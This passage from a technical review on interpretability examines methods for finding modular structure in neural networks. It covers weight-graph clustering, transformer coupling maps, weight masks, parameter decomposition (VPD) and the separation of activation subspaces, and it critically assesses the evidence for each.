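Further experiments tested whether gradient descent produces the structure automatically. Networks trained on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels couldn't learn the labels. Their n-cut averaged 2.34 before pruning, the same as for untrained networks, and 2.09 after pruning, no lower than for their shuffles. With 3,000 such images, networks without dropout memorised all the labels. Their n-cut averaged 2.46 before pruning and 1.88 after, against 2.01 for the shuffles, and all ten pruned networks had a lower n-cut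 than every shuffle. In these experiments, the structure therefore appeared only when networks learned the labels and were then pruned.

A stricter shuffle rearranged only the nonzero weights, which preserved the pattern of connections left by pruning. Representative networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were more clusterable than these copies, and these copies were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones. Both the pattern of surviving connections and their strengths therefore contribute to the networks' clusterability.

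Filan and colleagues (2021) also built datasets meant to reward parallel processing. In the "halves" datasets, each input combined two images. Networks trained on pairs of different things had higher relative clusterability than networks trained on pairs of the same thing, but not higher absolute clusterability. In a second version, "stack", both measures rose somewhat. This is weak support for the idea that functions show up as groups of strongly connected neurons, because a task made of two separate recognition problems should be especially likely to produce two visible modules. The networks may not have separated the problems, or may have done so in a way that the graph can't show, as in the rotated network.

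Filan and colleagues also found that much larger networks, trained to classify images, were more clusterable than their shuffled copies. ResNets, which have extra connections that skip layers, were especially clusterable even relative to their shuffles. Other large image models had lower n-cuts than small networks but, relative to their shuffles, were no more clusterable than most of them, so their lower n-cuts probably reflect their shape.

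### What the graph leaves out

Because the method uses no data, it counts connections that never carry a signal. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, so the weights leaving them have no effect on the network's output for any digit, but they still add to the degrees and volumes. Braun and colleagues describe the general case, in which changing the first layer's weights along any direction that the inputs never occupy has no effect on the output.

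The graph also omits biases, the constants that neurons add to the weighted sums of their inputs. A large negative bias can keep a ReLU neuron at zero on every realistic input, so no signal passes through the neuron even though its edges remain in the graph.

Rescaling a ReLU neuron is a more serious problem, because it can change the n-cut without changing the network's output on any input. If we give the baseline network ReLU neurons and add a connection of weight 0.5 from h<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>2</sub>, the same division into two groups has an n-cut of 0.14. Rescaling h<sub>1</sub> by a factor of 10 shrinks the added connection to 0.05, increases the weight from x<sub>1</sub> to 20 and lowers the n-cut to 0.007. Rescaling by 0.1 instead raises the n-cut to 0.58. An analyst could therefore call the network almost perfectly modular or badly entangled, although y<sub>2</sub> depends on x<sub>1</sub>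 to the same extent in each case. Multiplying all the weights in the network by the same number does not change the n-cut, because the cuts and volumes change by the same factor.

The problem is worst when training rewards a low n-cut, because the optimiser could lower the n-cut by rescaling neurons without separating anything. Filan and colleagues normalised the weights when they trained networks for clusterability. One way to normalise is to rescale each hidden neuron so that the squares of its incoming weights add up to 1. All three versions of the network above then have the same n-cut, 0.25. Normalising the outgoing weights instead would give 0.12, so scores are comparable only when they use the same normalisation.

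Shuffling the weights can show that their arrangement is unusual for weights of those sizes, but the sizes themselves are partly arbitrary. A good score relative to shuffled networks also doesn't show what the groups of neurons do. In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues therefore measure local specialisation separately, after clustering the neurons.

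### Later work on single layers

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) adapts spectral clustering to one weight matrix at a time, grouping the neurons on both sides of it. The score is the share of the total squared weight that lies inside groups, which by chance would be 1/k for k groups. In a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, two groups scored only 0.6, against a chance level of 0.5, and the paper reports similar results for the small language model Pythia-70m. Grouping by which weights receive similar gradients during training, instead of by weight size, helped only a little. Extra training can raise the score a lot, but the resulting groups were no more specialised.

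Researchers have also used the graph to check whether a change to training had the intended effect. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) assigns neurons in reinforcement-learning networks positions in space, penalises long connections between them, and then looks for communities with dense internal connections. By contrast, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* argues that modularity should come from learning where to send each input rather than from the structure of the weights.

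### Weight graphs in transformers

The original method does not fit transformers well, because most of their components have no weights directly connecting them. Attention heads and neurons read from and write to the residual stream, so whether one component can influence another depends on how the directions it writes to align with the directions the other reads from.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scores every such pair in seven language models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B, with a coupling coefficient:

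C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which one part writes, R is the matrix through which a later part reads, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine of the angle between the first neuron's write direction and the second neuron's read direction. If the directions were random, the average of C² would be 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream (768 in GPT-2 small).

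This score avoids the rescaling problem, since multiplying R or W by a constant changes the numerator and denominator equally. Rotations inside an attention head also cancel. But C ignores the overall strength of a connection, so two neurons with negligible weights can score 1. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares only the subspaces that two heads write to and read from. Wang points out that this also discards how strongly each head uses the different directions within its subspace.

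Training moves these scores far from chance. In GPT-2 small, among pairs in which one head's output can feed another's keys, 55% scored at least two standard deviations above the random level and 34% scored at least two below it. In untrained models, only 2–3% of pairs were that far from the random level on either side. GPT-2 small also has 140,927 pairs of neurons whose directions have a cosine of at least 0.2, while random directions would give about 14. Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 tend to be active together on ordinary text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

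So many pairs are above chance that random orientation is a poor standard for deciding which connections to draw. Wang instead compares each pair with other trained pairs of the same type, separated by the same number of layers, and keeps 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between GPT-2's heads. A community-detection algorithm then divides the heads into five groups. Each group spans at least eight of the twelve layers, so the groups are not the sets of consecutive layers that can give deep networks a low n-cut.

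One group of 30 heads contains all five of the model's known induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. To test the group, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much better it predicted the repeat. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of this improvement, while random sets of heads matched for size and layer removed a median of 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so grouping heads by their weights also found others that matter for copying.

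This is much better evidence for a functional module than a low n-cut, and it came from a graph built without any data. It is still only half of a double dissociation, because Wang ablated this group for its already known function and did not test what the other four do. The map also doesn't show which parts communicate on a given input, only which ones could.

Wang also used the scores to pick two directions in the residual stream that many heads share and that carry information about position. Deleting them removed 82–96% of the copying improvement in six models. The deletion also harmed much more than copying, raising the prediction error on ordinary text by 1.6 nats in GPT-2 small and 8.6 in Pythia-6.9B (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of this error). For the Pythia models, Wang needed activations as well as weights to choose the directions.

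Other recent studies also use a graph, but base its edges on activity. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) links each of 4,096 units to the 20 whose activations correlate with it most strongly over 1,000 samples. Such a graph reflects what the model does with real inputs, but it can link units from separate mechanisms when their inputs are correlated. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) links two neurons if they are often among the most important for the same prompts. It then tests on new prompts whether each group is necessary and sufficient for the model's prediction.

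## Finding the parameters that each computation uses

Parameters can also be modular in the sense that different computations use different parameters, even if those parameters are strongly connected. The rotated network was modular in this sense, although each of its hidden neurons connected to every input and output. Testing for this kind of modularity requires running the network, because which parameters a computation uses depends on the input.

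### Weight masks

In 2020, Csordás and colleagues introduced masks that keep only the weights needed for one subtask. Each weight of the frozen network starts with a 90% chance of being kept. Training adjusts these chances to preserve accuracy on the subtask, while a penalty pushes them all down. After training, the mask keeps every weight whose chance is above one half. It cannot rescale these weights, because rescaling could build a new function instead of finding an existing one.

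The masks can test whether a network uses different weights for different functions (specialisation) and whether it uses the same weights for a function wherever that function occurs (reuse).

To test specialisation, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input specifying the operation. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. The two sets of weights overlapped most in the input and output layers, which both operations have to use. In a feedforward network, removing the addition weights reduced accuracy to 13% on addition but only to 69% on multiplication. Removing the multiplication weights reduced accuracy to 17% on multiplication and 20% on addition, so the result is at best half of a double dissociation. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, removing either set of weights reduced accuracy to 6% or less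 on both operations.

One test of reuse involved training networks to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. An efficient network would use one adder for both sums. In the LSTM, however, removing the weights for a + b reduced accuracy on that sum to 2% and left c + d at 100%. Removing the weights for c + d reduced accuracy on that sum to 2% and left a + b at 99%. This is a nearly perfect double dissociation between two copies of the same function, so a double dissociation can't establish that two parts compute different functions.

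The masks can detect reuse. Csordás and colleagues copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair in a feedforward network, so that the hidden layers could not distinguish the pairs. The two masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers. They concluded that networks share weights mostly because functions share inputs and outputs, and much less because the functions are similar.

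Even image classifiers, which people expect to rely on shared features, had weights that served a single class. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained one mask on all ten classes and others on nine, leaving the output layer's connections to the missing class in place. With the nine-class masks, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40–60% in a small convolutional network and by almost 100% in a much deeper one, ResNet-110, while accuracy on the other classes barely changed. Without the weights for airplanes, the small network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. The small network's class-specific weights mattered more when it was trained with dropout, which also lowered the n-cut in the clustering experiments.

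Masks trained twice on the same network and subtask were very similar, with 93% of the weights in at least one mask appearing in both. But the measured sharing depends on the size of the network, and a penalty that is too weak can make separate modules look shared.

A mask also identifies weights that are sufficient for a function, but other weights may be able to perform it too. When the researchers left the input and output layers of the double-addition networks intact and removed only the hidden weights for one sum, accuracy stayed around 90% on both sums. The hidden layers apparently contained several subnetworks that could each do the addition. Deleting the weights in a mask may therefore not remove the function.

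### The case for parameters

Masks also require a researcher to choose the subtask in advance, and they include or exclude each weight as a whole. Selecting whole weights fails for the rotated network with an extra layer, because the two functions in its middle matrix can be separated only by writing the matrix as a sum. Parameter decomposition methods search for such sums without needing a list of subtasks.

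Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the earliest of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They argue that a network's mechanisms are vectors in parameter space, each a list with one number per network parameter. Everything the network learns in training is stored in a single such vector, so they consider it natural to look for the parts in the same space. The whole vector does everything the network does and the zero vector does nothing, so an individual mechanism should lie somewhere in between.

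Such a vector can include parts of many neurons, attention heads and layers. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. Braun and colleagues argue that one vector would still implement this knowledge, and that removing it should change the output only on inputs for which the network uses the fact. They add that activations are the results of mechanisms, and that describing a network in terms of its parameters should make editing and unlearning easier because both involve changing those parameters.

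This is a good argument about where to look for mechanisms, but it doesn't show that the parameters divide into mechanisms with separate uses. In the shared-weight network, everything learned in training is also stored in the parameters, but one weight is used for two purposes.

APD worked on toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. One network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and APD found a component for each function, although some components also carried part of another. But each component was as large as the whole network, and the method needed careful tuning, including a guess at how many components were active at once.

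*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, which needs less computation than APD because it uses smaller pieces that each lie in a single weight matrix. SPD tests which pieces matter by ablating them at random, whereas APD estimated this from gradients. SPD recovered the mechanisms of toy networks on which APD had failed, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended it to small transformers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then decomposed a complete small language model with a successor to SPD, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

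### How VPD divides a matrix

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of subcomponents:

W ≈ U<sub>1</sub>V<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + U<sub>2</sub>V<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the incoming activations point along one direction, V, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, U, to the output. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition.

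The same matrix can be written as a sum in many ways. The middle matrix of the rotated network, with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), can be split into one rank-one part for function A and one for function B. It can also be split into two rank-one parts that each keep one row and have zeros elsewhere. When x<sub>2</sub> is zero, the two activations entering the matrix are equal and cancel out in B's part, so A's part alone gives the correct output. The split by rows still needs both parts. VPD favours the split by function because that split needs fewer parts on such inputs.

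Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements:

- Parameter faithfulness: the subcomponents add up to the original weights. A remainder term absorbs any difference, and training keeps it small.
- Minimality: as few subcomponents as possible matter on each input.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: the subcomponents that matter on an input produce the right output, whichever of the others are also present.
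- Simplicity: each subcomponent does as little as possible.

To apply these requirements, VPD trains a second network to predict the causal importance g of every subcomponent at every position in a text. If g = 0, removing any fraction of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged. If g = 1, the subcomponent has to stay whole. During training, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

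where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps a mask of 1, while one with g = 0.25 can have any mask between 0.25 and 1. Training penalises differences between the outputs of the masked and original models, which pushes g up where a subcomponent is needed. A penalty on g pushes it down everywhere else.

A rank-one matrix is not necessarily simple, because it can serve two unrelated circuits. VPD therefore adds a penalty proportional to n log<sub>2</sub>(1 + n), where n is the number of times a subcomponent matters. Because this grows slightly faster than n, training favours splitting a subcomponent that matters 1,000 times, with a penalty of about 9,970, into two that matter 500 times each, with a total penalty of about 8,970.

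### Why the ablations are adversarial

The simplest test of a decomposition would set r to 0, which removes all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once. A useless decomposition can pass this test. Someone could invent a separate component for each text in the dataset, choose it to give the right output on that text, and declare all the others unimportant there. The result would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works.

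VPD excludes such tables by requiring the output to stay correct under every combination of full and partial ablations. A table would fail because restoring components that belong to other texts would make the output wrong. The requirement also lets explanations be combined, so if one set of components explains the output on one text and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

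There are too many combinations to test them all, so SPD draws r at random. But random ablations can hide large errors that cancel each other out. If 100 subcomponents are marked as unimportant, and 50 of them each raise an output by 1 while the other 50 each lower it by 1, random values of r typically change the output by about 3. Keeping all the subcomponents that raise the output and removing all those that lower it changes it by 50. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained only with random ablations had failures of this kind, and some combinations made the model's predictions worse than random guesses. VPD therefore uses an optimiser, called the adversary, to find values of r that make the output as wrong as possible, and trains on those too.

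Requiring robustness to every possible adversary would be too strict. In a network with superposition, circuits that an input does not use still add a little random noise, and an unrestricted adversary could keep only the noise that pushes in one direction. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate a decomposition with an adversary that must keep each subcomponent's value of r the same across a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic faults. They have not settled how much robustness a faithful decomposition needs.

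### Grouping subcomponents into components

A mechanism can involve several matrices, so VPD includes a clustering step that joins subcomponents into full parameter components. It looks for the grouping with the shortest description, as measured by

cost = Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub>(log<sub>2</sub> k + αd<sub>i</sub>)

Here k is the number of groups, s<sub>i</sub> is how often group i matters and d<sub>i</sub> is the number of subcomponents in it. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to name one group, and α sets the penalty for having to inspect large groups. The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs, choosing at random among the merges that most reduce the value of the expression.

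Merging helps when subcomponents usually matter together. If two subcomponents among 10,000 groups matter equally often, and each matters 90% of the time that the other does, merging them lowers the objective for any α below about 60. If the overlap is 50%, α has to be below about 6.6. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and mostly analysed single subcomponents, which were usually interpretable without clustering. The method compares importance only at the same position in the text, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act on different words.

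### Results on a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD divided the model's 24 attention and feedforward matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were ever important enough to count as in use. On average, 205 of these 9,972 (2.1%) mattered at each position.

Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94 nats. The original model reached that error after about 12% of its training, so the selected subcomponents perform like a much weaker model. Under random ablation the error was 2.84, equivalent to 27% of training. The decomposition was only partly robust to the adversary. The KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities) between the masked model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 40 after 320 steps.

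Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, which replace a layer with a wider one in which few units are active at a time. VPD lost less accuracy than standard transcoders for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. But standard transcoders are trained to match each layer's activations, whereas VPD is trained to match the model's final output. VPD's advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, although those transcoders overfitted to their training objective. Giving VPD up to eight times as many subcomponents did not increase the number it used, while larger transcoders used more units almost in proportion to their size.

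VPD also found attention mechanisms that do not correspond to individual heads. In the second layer, every query and key subcomponent spanned more than one head. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on more than 96% of tokens, together direct attention to recent words. Deleting that query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent words in every head that had attended to them strongly, whereas deleting any other query subcomponent had little effect. The same query subcomponent interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks, which makes several heads attend to the last boundary in the text. A graph like Wang's, which treats each head as one node, cannot separate these two behaviours.

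### A circuit for choosing a pronoun

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. To find the subcomponents responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues recomputed the causal importances for this one prediction, using random and adversarial ablations. This left 150 subcomponents. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each influenced the others.

The strongest path to the output starts at "princess", where subcomponents in the first layer respond to female words. Attention in the last layer carries this information to "lost". Deleting the last subcomponent on this path changes the model's top prediction to "his". A second path responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The circuit for "The prince lost" has 160 subcomponents, and 95 of them also appear in the princess circuit at the same positions.

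Repeating the search without random or adversarial ablations gave a circuit of only six subcomponents, which followed the same two paths and predicted "her" with a probability of 0.895. But when an adversary could restore parts of the model outside the circuit, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the 150-part circuit. The six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out the parts that suppress competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits found with masks are incomplete in the same way.

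The circuit also shows how a parameter component differs from a module for an ability. The attention step that carries "female" forward uses query and key subcomponents that are active on almost every token, so deleting all 150 subcomponents to remove this one prediction would damage much else that the model does.

### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If subcomponents have separate effects, changing one should change only one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. In one matrix, they found six subcomponents that respond to the opening character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and rarely to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the direction that one of the six writes with a direction that makes the letter "o" more likely, so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

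The edit worked but had side effects. The researchers measured changes in the model's predictions for the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon and for text elsewhere. For comparison, they used LoRA, a standard technique, to train a small low-rank change to the same matrix. Trained on ten examples, LoRA gave a better trade-off than the edit near the emoticons but a worse one elsewhere. With 947 examples, it was better in both places.

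Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge they picked this example because so few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons. It is therefore a favourable case, and ordinary training still did better when it had enough data. However, they used the subcomponent to find LoRA's training examples, so a decomposition could also help find the data that an edit requires.

### Limits

The components VPD finds depend on the dataset as well as the network. If x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> were always equal in the example with the middle matrix, a single rank-one part of the matrix could give the correct output on every input. VPD might then combine A and B, although a change of basis would still separate them. The dataset also provides no evidence about parameters that matter only on text it doesn't contain, such as a rare phrase that triggers unusual behaviour.

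VPD also assumes that there are separate mechanisms to find. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, and they note that whether such mechanisms exist outside toy networks is partly a philosophical question. Researchers can check the results for a toy network directly against known mechanisms, but the evidence for the language model is indirect: few subcomponents matter at a time, their uses are often recognisable, and the output survives many ablations. The large errors under a strong adversary are evidence against a clean division into mechanisms.

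The result also depends on how one measures simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues approximate it with rank and frequency of use, and say that no principled general measure exists. Rank depends on how the network is divided into layers, so the same computation can look more complex when spread over two layers. Their circuit diagrams show which subcomponents influence which others on one input, but do not describe the calculation well enough to reproduce the output.

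The method also takes a lot of compute. The network that predicts causal importance has eight layers of width 2,048 and roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model itself. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a different parameter decomposition, tested VPD on larger models and found that it performed poorly on Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b. VPD's interpretability score was 0.34–0.37 on GPT-2 but only 0.20–0.22 on Qwen-3-8b, and adding a penalty to make the components sparser did not help. Inadequate tuning may explain some of this, since Bushnaq and colleagues say that several settings usually need extensive adjustment for each new model.

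## Separating functions in the activations

Researchers can also leave a network's parameters alone and look for parts of its activations that serve different functions. The simplest approach is to group neurons by what drives them (upstream measures) or by what they affect (downstream measures).

### Grouping neurons by cause or effect

In 2022, Lange and colleagues compared these upstream and downstream groupings in small networks that recognised handwritten digits. They trained 270 networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, using different amounts of dropout and different penalties on large weights. After discarding 21 with an accuracy below 80%, they measured the similarity of every pair of neurons in a layer in four ways:

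- Covariance (upstream): how strongly the two activations vary together across images.
- Input sensitivity (upstream): whether small changes to the same pixels affect both neurons.
- Output sensitivity (downstream): whether small changes to the two neurons affect the same outputs.
- Loss Hessian (downstream): how much the effect of one neuron on the loss depends on the other, as Lipson proposed.

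The researchers used each measure with and without normalisation, and searched for the groups of neurons that maximised Q. The upstream measures usually produced similar groups, and so did the downstream measures, but the upstream and downstream groups had little in common. Untrained networks showed the same difference, and training reduced it only slightly. So neurons that respond to the same inputs don't necessarily do the same job later in the network. The difference might be smaller on a task with clearer parts, since digit recognition may not have a meaningful modular solution.

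Dropout raised Q far more than the weight penalties did, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower Q. They attribute the increase to dropout making neurons near-copies of each other, so that one can stand in when another drops out. They suggest this may also be why dropout lowered the n-cut when Filan and colleagues clustered weights. A high modularity score can therefore come from redundancy rather than a division of labour.

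All eight measures assign whole neurons to groups. They would miss functions that occupy separate directions, as in the rotated network.

### Reordering, rotating and stretching

Saha and colleagues look for such directions by multiplying a layer's activations h by a matrix T and dividing the result into three blocks:

Th = [z<sub>A</sub>, z<sub>B</sub>, z<sub>res</sub>]

The first two blocks should each carry one function. The third, the residual subspace, holds everything else, so that the method doesn't have to force unrelated information into A or B. The researchers allow three kinds of matrix:

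- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each function must have neurons of its own.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the activations. Each function can involve every neuron, but the subspaces must be perpendicular.
- An invertible matrix can also stretch and shear the activations, so the subspaces can meet at other angles.

Each kind of matrix includes the one before it, and the most restricted kind that separates two functions shows how the network arranges them. For invertible matrices, the researchers limit the condition number (the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest). Without this limit, a matrix could magnify a tiny difference in activity until it looked like a separate subspace.

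A small example shows why rotation may not be enough. Suppose one neuron, h<sub>1</sub>, holds a + b, another, h<sub>2</sub>, holds b, and the next layer recovers a by subtracting. With a = 2 and b = 3, the activations are (5, 3). Deleting the second neuron gives (5, 0), which removes b but also changes the recovered a from 2 to 5. Removing only a requires subtracting a multiple of (1, 0), and removing only b requires subtracting a multiple of (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart, but a rotation gives only perpendicular directions. The invertible map (h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>), whose condition number is only about 2.6, recovers (2, 3), so either number can be set to zero without changing the other.

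The researchers train T differently in different networks. For recurrent networks, they train it together with two linear readouts. One must produce task A's answers from z<sub>A</sub> alone, and the other must produce task B's answers from z<sub>B</sub> alone. Each subspace must therefore contain enough information for its own task, but it may also contain information about the other task.

Existing vision and language models have no such pair of tasks, so for them the researchers use contrastive learning. Each training example x comes with a partner x<sup>+</sup> that shares property A but differs in property B. The loss for z<sub>A</sub> is

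−log( e<sup>s(x, x⁺)/τ</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>s(x, x<sub>j</sub>)/τ</sup> )

where s is the similarity of two examples within the subspace, the x<sub>j</sub> are other examples for comparison, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. The loss is low when x is closer to its partner than to the other examples, so z<sub>A</sub> has to represent A and ignore B. A matching loss with the roles exchanged trains z<sub>B</sub>.

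### Double dissociations in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues summarise their ablations of the recurrent networks with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max( min(Δ<sub>1</sub><sup>sel</sup>, Δ<sub>2</sub><sup>sel</sup>) − max(Δ<sub>1</sub><sup>col</sup>, Δ<sub>2</sub><sup>col</sup>), 0 )

Δ<sub>i</sub><sup>sel</sup> is the intended drop in accuracy on task i when its own subspace is removed, and Δ<sub>i</sub><sup>col</sup> is the collateral drop when the other task's subspace is removed. The index compares the smaller intended drop with the larger collateral drop, so it is positive only if both intended drops are larger than both collateral drops.

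The main experiment used networks of 256 neurons trained on 11 tasks from cognitive neuroscience. In the Anti task, the network sees a stimulus and must respond in the opposite direction. In DM1, it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which squeezes every value between −1 and 1. Judged by how much their activity varied during each task, 74% of neurons in the softplus networks specialised in Anti or DM1, compared with 30% in the tanh networks.

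| Method of separating Anti from DM1 | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons chosen by specialisation | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A learned permutation raised the tanh score only to 0.08, so the failure was not just due to a poor choice of neurons. The tanh networks separate the two tasks, but along directions that mix many neurons.

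These scores somewhat favour the method. During training, the researchers kept the version of T that did best on an approximate measure of selective damage, and the linear scores are the best across all the subspace sizes and condition limits they tried. The small drop from 0.73 to 0.70 must come from the fitting procedure, because every rotation is an invertible linear map.

A second experiment needed the full linear map. Ten tanh networks saw noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, and a context signal told them which to report. Neurons and rotations gave a DDI near zero for every subspace size from 2 to 50 dimensions. Linear maps with 15 dimensions per subspace averaged 0.277. The accuracies after ablation were:

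| Ablated part | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Residual subspace | 72% | 72% |

The DDIs of 0.28 and 0.73 are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. The 0.28 comes from a task with two possible answers, where a network that guesses still gets 50% right. Reducing accuracy from 87% to chance therefore gives a DDI of at most 0.37, and the motion subspace's 0.28 is close to that limit.

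The last row of the table is a reason not to treat the two subspaces as complete modules. Removing the residual harms both tasks about equally, so the residual contains something that both use. A double dissociation shows that each task depends on something the other can do without, but both tasks may also depend on a large shared remainder.

### Content and style, syntax and meaning

In vision models, Saha and colleagues tried to separate an image's content (the scene and its objects) from its style (texture, colours and artistic rendering). They trained T on 800 photographs, each rendered in 800 styles, and tested it on 100 other photographs, each rendered in 100 other styles. Each test image therefore shared its content with 99 other test images and its style with another 99.

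Saha and colleagues say in their abstract that content dissociates from style, and syntax from semantics, "under subspace ablation". However, their main tests in vision and language models measure retrieval by counting matching nearest neighbours, and don't ablate anything. They describe the missing experiment themselves, which is to remove the content subspace and see whether the model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures.

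The results for the image transformer Swin-Base are ratios between how often an image's 99 nearest neighbours share a property with it in the right subspace and how often they do in the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

| Transformation | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other vision models showed the same progression. The main exceptions were ResNets, where even invertible maps reached ratios of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

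The tests on language models used 627 sentences. For each, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 70 paraphrases and 70 sentences with the same grammatical template but different words. One test mixed one paraphrase with the 70 template sentences, and another mixed one template sentence with the 70 paraphrases. The scores below give the relative advantage of the intended subspace when only the nearest neighbour counts. A score of 0 means that both subspaces do equally well, and 1 means that only the intended one ever succeeds.

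| Transformation | Pythia-410M, syntax | Pythia-410M, meaning | GPT-2 XL, syntax | GPT-2 XL, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Invertible | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The table's figures are for Pythia-410M, as its caption states, although the paper's main text attributes them to GPT-2 XL. An appendix with results for both models confirms the caption. The mistake matters because a rotation separates meaning just as well as an invertible map in Pythia-410M, whereas in GPT-2 XL the more flexible invertible map works much better. Separating meaning is also less surprising than separating syntax, because paraphrases often share words.

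### Could the map create the separation?

A sufficiently flexible transformation can find any structure in any network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) makes this point about causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a given algorithm by intervening on both and comparing the results. If the map between the two can be any invertible nonlinear function, every network matches every algorithm. Saha and colleagues allow only linear maps, but a linear map on hundreds of dimensions still has many free parameters.

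In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average DDI of 0.261. As controls, random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. In Swin-Base, the control was training with shuffled content and style labels, which gave ratios of about 1.

The method also found no clean separation where none should exist. Two tests paired DM1 with a variant of itself. One variant added a delay between the stimuli, and the other required the network to ignore some of its input. Because these tasks share their core computation, a clean separation would be suspicious. Even with the most favourable settings, the DDI never exceeded 0.052. The researchers also tried to separate an image of a handwritten digit from its category, which is impossible because the exact image determines the digit. The supposed category subspace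 was no better at retrieving categories than the content subspace.

These are good controls against a map that fits noise. They are less informative about the condition limit, since some of the vision maps had condition numbers around 10,000. However, the separation also appeared at much lower values. The controls also don't show whether the vision model uses the separation. Shuffling the labels destroys real patterns in the images, so a map that only recovered those patterns would pass this control. The same test on an untrained network would be more informative, but the controls do not include one.

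### Features of the data or features of the model

Some interpretability researchers make a more general version of this complaint, arguing that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation reveals features of the activations, which may not be the features the model uses in its computation. Activations are transformed inputs, so they inherit patterns from the data whether or not later layers use those patterns. For example, if every input (x, y) lies on a complicated curve, the activations will trace a version of that curve even in a model that treats x and y as unrelated.

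In a second example, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers might read colour and shape separately. But a method that minimises the number of active features per input will produce four features, such as "blue square", because then only one is active at a time instead of two. We can't tell from the activations alone which description matches the model.

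Computation also leaves by-products in the activations. Suppose a layer approximates x² with ten ReLU neurons, and the next layer uses only the weighted sum that gives x². The other nine dimensions also vary with x, so a researcher might find patterns in them that look meaningful, even though these dimensions don't affect the output.

The motion and colour networks contained information along directions that they did not depend on. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and another for colour. Each direction accounted for more than three quarters of the variance in its quantity, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

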